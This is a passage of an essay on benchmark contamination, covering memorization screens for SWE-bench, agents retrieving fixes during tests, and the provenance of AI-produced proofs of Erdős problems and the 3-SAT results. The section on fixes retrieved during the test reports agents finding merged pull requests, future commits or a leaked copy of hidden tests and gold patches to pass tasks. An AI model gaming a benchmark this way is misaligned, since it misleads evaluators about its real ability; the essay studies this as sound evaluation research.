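The GitHub user kmdupr33 argues in *anthropic-error* that the lead would remain after this kind of filtering even if memorization caused all of it. In a short simulation, an older model solves about 400 of 500 problems. A newer model solves the same 400 and, from memory, about 50 of the remaining 100, so its 10-point lead is entirely due to memorization. The newer model also gets higher memorization scores on those 50 problems.

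The simulation then filters each model by its own memorization scores. If a perfect filter removes the 50 memorized problems for the newer model only, that model has solved 400 of 450, or 88.9%, while the older model has still solved 400 of 500, or 80%. The newer model's lead hardly changes, because the filter removed 50 hard problems from its test but not from the older model's.

Anthropic didn't filter this way. Under its rule, the 50 problems disappear for both models, each has solved 400 of 450, and the lead is zero. With the imperfect memorization scores in the simulation, the two rules give these expected leads:

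| Threshold | Each model filtered separately | Problems removed for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (nothing removed) | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

The published objection therefore does not hold for the procedure in the system card. If the auditor were as good as the simulated one, shared removal at 0.7 would shrink a lead that came entirely from memorization by more than half. The actual lead shrank by at most 14% on Pro, 27% on Verified and 37% on Multilingual.

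Another version of the objection still holds. If the auditor gave memorized patches the same scores as all the others, shared removal would remove the same proportion of memorized and honest solutions, and the lead would stay at 10 points at every threshold. Anthropic argues that its result is robust because it holds at any threshold, but changing the threshold can't reveal memorization that doesn't affect the scores. The auditor might miss a fix if the model remembered the idea but wrote different code, since code can come directly from a source and share little text with it, as the rewritten repositories showed.

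Memorization could explain the whole lead only if the auditor missed about two thirds of the memorized solutions. On Verified, a 13.1-point lead is about 65 problems. If the screen removed 50 problems and left a 9.6-point lead, the model is still ahead by about 43 problems. The auditor could have missed that many, since nobody has measured its miss rate. Anthropic also points to similar gains on internal benchmarks that aren't in any training data, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the auditor.

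The case for the absolute score is weaker than the case for the lead. Mythos Preview failed about 30 of the 500 Verified problems per run. Even if all of these were among the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously flawed, the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some of them, and o3 may have solved others occasionally. But passing so many tests with unstated requirements suggests the model knew some of the fixes, either from the benchmark or from later versions of the projects.

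### Later system cards

Anthropic continued to refer to the screen but published less about its results. In a footnote to its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, it said that the screen had flagged some SWE-bench problems and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without them. The blogger ddxgz objected in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic still reported the unfiltered 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro and didn't say which problems it had flagged or what the filtered score was. Outsiders couldn't apply the same filter to a competitor's results.

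In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported scores of 95.5% and 95% on Verified. The section gives no new figures for the memorization screen and refers readers to the Mythos Preview card, so it provides no evidence about memorization in the newer models. In April, Anthropic had said that SWE-bench Pro had *no* public leakage of the reference solutions, but in June it described the leakage as *reduced*. The SWE-bench section of the September card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 no longer includes Verified and covers only Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal.

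### Fixes retrieved during the test

A patch may also match the gold patch because the agent found the fix on a web page during the attempt. Comparing patches alone can't distinguish this from memory. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), a study from the coding-software company Cursor, examined what agents did before producing their patches. An auditing model read the problem and complete transcript for each of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, one per public task in SWE-bench Pro, without being shown whether the attempt had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving the fix instead of deriving it.

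In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's version history, which still contained the future commit with the fix. These actions appear in the transcript as commands. One agent used GitHub's API to list the files changed by a particular pull request. Another, running Cursor's Composer 2.5 model, displayed the commit with the fix and then applied it directly.

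Commands like these are good evidence of retrieval even when the fix is a canonical answer. The transcript is less conclusive when an agent works out a solution first and then looks up the official one. Jain doesn't give the auditor's error rate or say how it handled such cases.

Cursor checked the effect on scores by sealing the test environment. Before each run, it replaced the version history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to approved sites for installing software packages. The table shows the scores before and after the environment was sealed. Models with an effort setting ran at the highest level.

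| Benchmark | Model | Standard | Sealed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |

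Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on Pro. Its results suggest that the sealed environment does little harm to a model that rarely looks up fixes, so most of the larger drops probably come from losing access to answers. Blocking documentation that a programmer would normally be allowed to read could still account for some of the loss.

Opus 4.8 apparently didn't need most of the fixes it retrieved. If it passed 87.1% of the 731 tasks, the 63% of its successes that the auditor attributed to retrieval come to about 401 tasks. In the sealed environment it passed about 103 fewer tasks overall. Even if retrieval caused that entire loss, only about a quarter of the 401 successes depended on it. An evaluator would overestimate the model's ability by about 14 points if they kept all 401, but would greatly underestimate it if they deleted them all.

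Small details of the setup can prompt an agent to look for the answer. In a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq, the agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the test machine's copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution. Another agent found a copy of SWE-bench online that included the hidden tests and the gold patch. Cursor also saw more attempts to find the answer when its prompt told the model to work without stopping, so the 63% applies to one model under one set of instructions.

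SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future commits from the test environments, but Cursor used copies made before that change. Neither the removal nor Cursor's internet block affects what a model learned in training, so Opus 4.8's 73.0% in the sealed environment may still include fixes it remembered.

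## Mathematical proofs

A theorem determines parts of its proof. Solvers who take the standard route all need the same key lemma, but their notation, order of steps, unusual constructions and mistakes can differ. Only the parts that can differ help an auditor work out where a proof came from.

### Two proofs of one theorem

Infinitely many primes, such as 3, 7, 11 and 19, leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Two writers might prove this as follows.

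*Proof A.* Suppose p₁, p₂, …, pₖ are the only such primes, and let N = 4p₁p₂⋯pₖ − 1. N is odd and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. If all its prime factors left remainder 1, N would too, so some prime factor q leaves remainder 3. Then q is one of the listed primes, so it divides both 4p₁p₂⋯pₖ and N. It must also divide their difference, which is 1, but no prime divides 1.

*Proof B.* Take any positive whole number n and let M = 4 × n! − 1, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. By the same remainder argument, M has a prime factor r that leaves remainder 3. If r were n or smaller, it would divide n! and therefore also 1. So r is larger than n, and for every n there is a larger prime of this kind.

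Both proofs subtract 1 from a multiple of 4 and use the same fact about remainders. This overlap is almost no evidence of copying, because any proof in Euclid's style needs a number not divisible by any of the known primes and a reason why it has a prime factor of the right kind. The writers had more freedom to choose between a product and a factorial, and between proof by contradiction and a direct argument. They could also have avoided Euclid's method by citing Dirichlet's theorem, which includes this case.

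An arbitrary construction would be much stronger evidence of contamination than a standard one. N = 28p₁p₂⋯pₖ − 1 works as well as the version with 4, but there is no reason to choose 28. If one unexposed writer in 1,000 would use 28, and a model that had seen a proof with 28 would repeat it half the time, the likelihood ratio is 500. If the probabilities of using the usual 4 are 0.9 with exposure and 0.6 without, the ratio is 1.5.

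As in exams, a shared mistake is strong evidence of copying only if few people would make it. To prove that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4n + 3, some writers use N = 4p₁p₂⋯pₖ + 3, where p₁, …, pₖ are primes of that form, and forget to leave 3 off the list. The proof then fails. If 3 is the only prime listed, N is 15, or 3 × 5, and its only prime factor of the form 4n + 3 is 3, which is already on the list. Many students could make this mistake independently, but they would be much less likely to cite the same wrong page number by chance.

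### Short proofs in Lean

Lean is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Its users write proofs largely with tactics, which are commands that construct part of a proof automatically. A benchmark usually supplies the formal statement, and the solver writes what comes after `by`:

```
theorem double_lt (a b : ℕ) (h : a < b) : 2 * a + 1 < 2 * b := by
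  omega
```

The tactic `omega` proves many statements about adding and comparing whole numbers, so the entire proof can be one word. If 80% of solvers who had not seen the reference proof would also write `omega`, a match has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.25 in favor of contamination. Before comparing proofs, an auditor can try the standard tactics on every problem and leave out those that a single tactic solves.

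Identical proofs are also likely when the theorem is already in Lean's main library, Mathlib. To prove that there is a prime at least as large as n, a solver can name the library's theorem `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, and Lean has a search command that finds such theorems. A match then shows only that the solver could use the library.

As with code, longer formal proofs are less likely to match in full when written independently. Their writers choose how to name intermediate facts and divide the proof into lemmas, and may include unnecessary steps. Mechanical simplification removes many of these differences, as it did when it reduced the two versions of Euclid's proof described at the start to one. It can show that two proofs use the same argument, but it also removes the best evidence of copying.

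### Gemini and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website the hundreds of unsolved problems that Paul Erdős left in his papers and talks. A problem marked "open" there may already have a published solution that nobody has connected with it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 helped find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

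Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an agent called Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems marked open in December 2025. Aletheia's own checker kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
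| Correct, but for a misread or misstated problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. For five of these, Aletheia pointed to the published solution. For the other four, it produced a solution and people later found an older one. Nobody had found a precedent for the remaining four problems, including two that Aletheia answered only in part. So people found an older solution for half of the eight problems where Aletheia supplied its own argument.

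Finding the precedents took longer than any other step. The team's specialists first checked the answers and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. The team then circulated the solutions privately and updated the paper after publication as readers found more precedents. The number of apparently new results fell from nine to four, and every decrease was due to problems with the literature rather than mathematical errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still lists five new results and eight old ones, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. Feng and colleagues call their count an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that people had also discovered the remaining solutions years ago but didn't think them worth publishing.

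For the four rediscoveries, the team read Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken the solution directly from the literature. They acknowledge that the model could still have absorbed it in training or through an intermediate source. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces what it learned without giving credit. Recall may leave no trace in a log, so the logs can't confirm the label "independent rediscovery". Formal verification can't confirm it either, because Lean accepts any correct proof, whether copied or original.

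### Older proofs found later

In the best-known precedent, Aletheia found a simple counterexample for Erdős problem 397, and a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Lean system Aristotle later found the same one. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problem was on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems circulate widely online, so both systems may have seen a solution. But contest problems are also meant to be solvable in a few hours, and any good solver may try the same simple counterexample first. The match alone can't show whether the systems had seen the answer or reached it independently. Feng and colleagues concluded that some open Erdős problems are completely elementary.

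Problem 1089 had a less visible precedent. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers it, though its authors seem not to have known they had solved an Erdős problem. Searching training data for the wording of the question would probably miss the remark.

For problem 281, the AI proof differs from the older one, which is evidence that the model didn't simply recall it. A theorem can also be new even though its proof is not very original. GPT-5.2 Pro solved problems 401, 728 and 729 with arguments that appear inspired by earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for those results and is also on the Gemini team, stresses how closely the proofs follow human arguments.

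Feng and colleagues say that modern mathematicians rarely duplicate published results in this way. They suspect it happens so often with AI because the solutions were too simple to attract attention when people found them.

If an earlier solution to a problem Aletheia solved turns up later, details in Aletheia's proof would help to assess it. In problem 654, Erdős asked whether, among n points with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia answered no by placing half the points on the vertical axis at heights ±3ᵏ and the other half on the horizontal axis at ±2ᵏ. From any point on one axis, the two points of each ± pair on the other axis are equally far away, so no point has more than about three quarters of n distances. Another solver might well think of this arrangement, but Aletheia's proof also has two unnecessary features. Its exponents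 start at 10, although 1 would do, and it includes a lemma, not needed for the upper bound, showing that two sets of distances don't overlap. An older solution with both features would almost certainly share a source with Aletheia's.

In problem 652, Aletheia relied on a theorem by Pach and Sharir, while GPT-5.2 Pro used a more recent result. Aletheia misstated the theorem's exponents as 2/3 and 2/3 instead of 3/5 and 4/5. The theorem's general formula gives the wrong exponents for k = 2 instead of k = 3, so two solvers could make this mistake independently. Aletheia cited the theorem as "Theorem 2.1" in a 1992 paper, which the team couldn't find. A second proof with the same citation would be much stronger evidence of a common source than one with the same wrong exponents.

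### First Proof

Mathematicians can avoid some of these problems by posing questions whose proofs they have kept private. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research, encrypted the answers, and released their solutions on February 13, 2026. Anyone could work on the problems for a week, and the organizers set no rules and graded nothing (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The first batch therefore gives no success rate, and people may have helped with any correct proof submitted that week. Its solutions are now public, so it is no longer a clean test of models trained after their release.

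The second batch was a controlled benchmark of ten more problems. The organizers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built on publicly available models. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the models were public by May 28, 2026, and experts refereed each proof for correctness and clarity. Ten problems give imprecise results. If a system solves six, its true success rate on such problems could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

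A model cannot have trained on a proof that its contributor kept secret, but someone else may have published another proof or a more general theorem that settles the question. Contributors may not know of such a result, just as nobody had connected the 1981 remark with problem 1089. Checking for one requires the same slow literature search as the Erdős problems.

Comparing many unpublished proofs with models' proofs for the same problems would also show how often independent solvers choose the same argument in research mathematics. If a model uses the same key lemma as the contributor of an unpublished proof, it can't have copied the lemma from that proof.

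### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published results by their AI models on 3-SAT that may be a case of convergence. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. Trying every combination of n true-or-false variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Both companies refuted the hypothesis with faster algorithms.

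The table combines details from Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Lance Fortnow's Computational Complexity post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Szeider's note *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas covered | Clauses of any fixed length | Clauses of length three |
| Uses randomness | No | No |
| Counts all solutions | Yes | Yes |
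| Exponent in the running time | O(n log log n / √log n) | o(n), meaning it grows more slowly than n |
| Checked in Lean | Yes, with a slightly weaker bound | Yes |
| Earliest date given | October 25, on the manuscript | October 16, for the core algorithm |
| Made public | October 26 | October 27 |

Any algorithm that refutes the hypothesis has to run in 2^o(n) time or come arbitrarily close to it, so the similar running times are weak evidence of a shared method. Counting solutions is stronger evidence, because the hypothesis only concerns whether one exists. But an algorithm that adds up contributions from all possible assignments also produces the count, so two teams that independently used that kind of method would both get it.

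Both algorithms are also only slightly faster than the hypothesis allows, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would have refuted the hypothesis too. But Brunner and colleagues consider it plausible that no algorithm that fast exists, in which case the similarity follows from the problem itself.

According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Google DeepMind reduced the exponent in the running time of matrix multiplication to 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October. OpenAI then proved that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits. That limit could be why two papers both reach 2.25, but two that both reached 2.37117 would probably share a method.

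Fortnow's post doesn't compare the two 3-SAT algorithms, and Anthropic's abstract and provenance statement say only that OpenAI has a similar result. These sources show that the theorems are close, but not that the methods are. The most useful details to compare would be arbitrary ones. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound amounts to trying every combination for inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number follows from how the proof sets its parameters. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduced one such threshold, for a related problem, from 2^68364 clauses to about 2^1016. Very different parameters could therefore have worked, so the two papers would be unlikely to share the same ones by chance.

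Other people soon found simpler proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted theirs by October 28, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another a month later. These people could all have read the original papers, so their proofs don't count as independent solutions. The simpler proofs suggest that the original ones contained machinery the theorem doesn't need, and that machinery would be a good place to look for overlaps that point to contamination.

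The dates largely rule out copying from the published papers. OpenAI announced its result before Anthropic's paper was public, and Anthropic says that its model found the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, with no human input. That date comes from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic's researchers also worked with Claude to improve the presentation before posting the paper, so the dates are weaker evidence about its wording than about the algorithm.

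Information can also spread before publication. Willison describes a dispute in September 2026 over work related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, heard that OpenAI had picked up a rumour about a breakthrough at Anthropic. They contacted OpenAI and learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach OpenAI's AI used, so the similarity doesn't show that either side took the idea from the other. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even a rumour that someone had refuted it would have helped a team, by leading it to look for an algorithm instead of a proof that none exists. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published dates don't rule it out.

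In November, both companies also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Matching results like these are less surprising when two companies run strong models on the same famous problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October 6 release solved 372 problems, fewer than 10% of those it had tried. If another company tried the same problems and independently solved 10% of them, about 37 of its solutions would overlap with OpenAI's, and more if the same problems were easy for both. Independent convergence is therefore the most likely explanation for the two refutations, although the same published literature probably helped both models.

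### New theorems and old benchmarks

A model can't have recalled a proof from its training data if nobody had proved the theorem before. The evidence of original work is weaker when an earlier proof is more likely to have been overlooked. Old solutions to the Erdős problems went unnoticed because they were obscure, but an earlier refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would probably have been noticed, since researchers had based many other results on the hypothesis. The refutations are therefore much better evidence than the four remaining Erdős results that a model can find new proofs.

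A model's proofs of new theorems don't show how it got its answers on an old benchmark. For example, an evaluator might think there is a 20% chance that a model was exposed to a benchmark problem, and that it would solve the problem with probability 0.95 if exposed and 0.3 if not. A correct answer then raises the probability of exposure to 44%. If the evaluator learns that the model can prove new theorems, they might raise the 0.3 to 0.9, and the same answer would raise the probability of exposure only to 21%. The answer is then no longer much evidence of contamination, but the original 20% remains, because a model that can prove new theorems may still have been trained on the benchmark.

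A few successes are also weak evidence of a model's success rate. A model may prove a famous conjecture even if part of its score on an old benchmark comes from memorized proofs. Anthropic's internal model wrote 14 million tokens to find its core algorithm, far more than an ordinary benchmark attempt would use, and a publicly released model may not have the same ability.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of conjectures by human mathematicians to avoid counting only selected successes. This gives a success rate for open conjectures, which may be much harder or easier than the problems on the old benchmark. To check the old score, an evaluator needs unpublished problems of the same kind and difficulty, or versions of the old problems altered so that a memorized proof no longer works.
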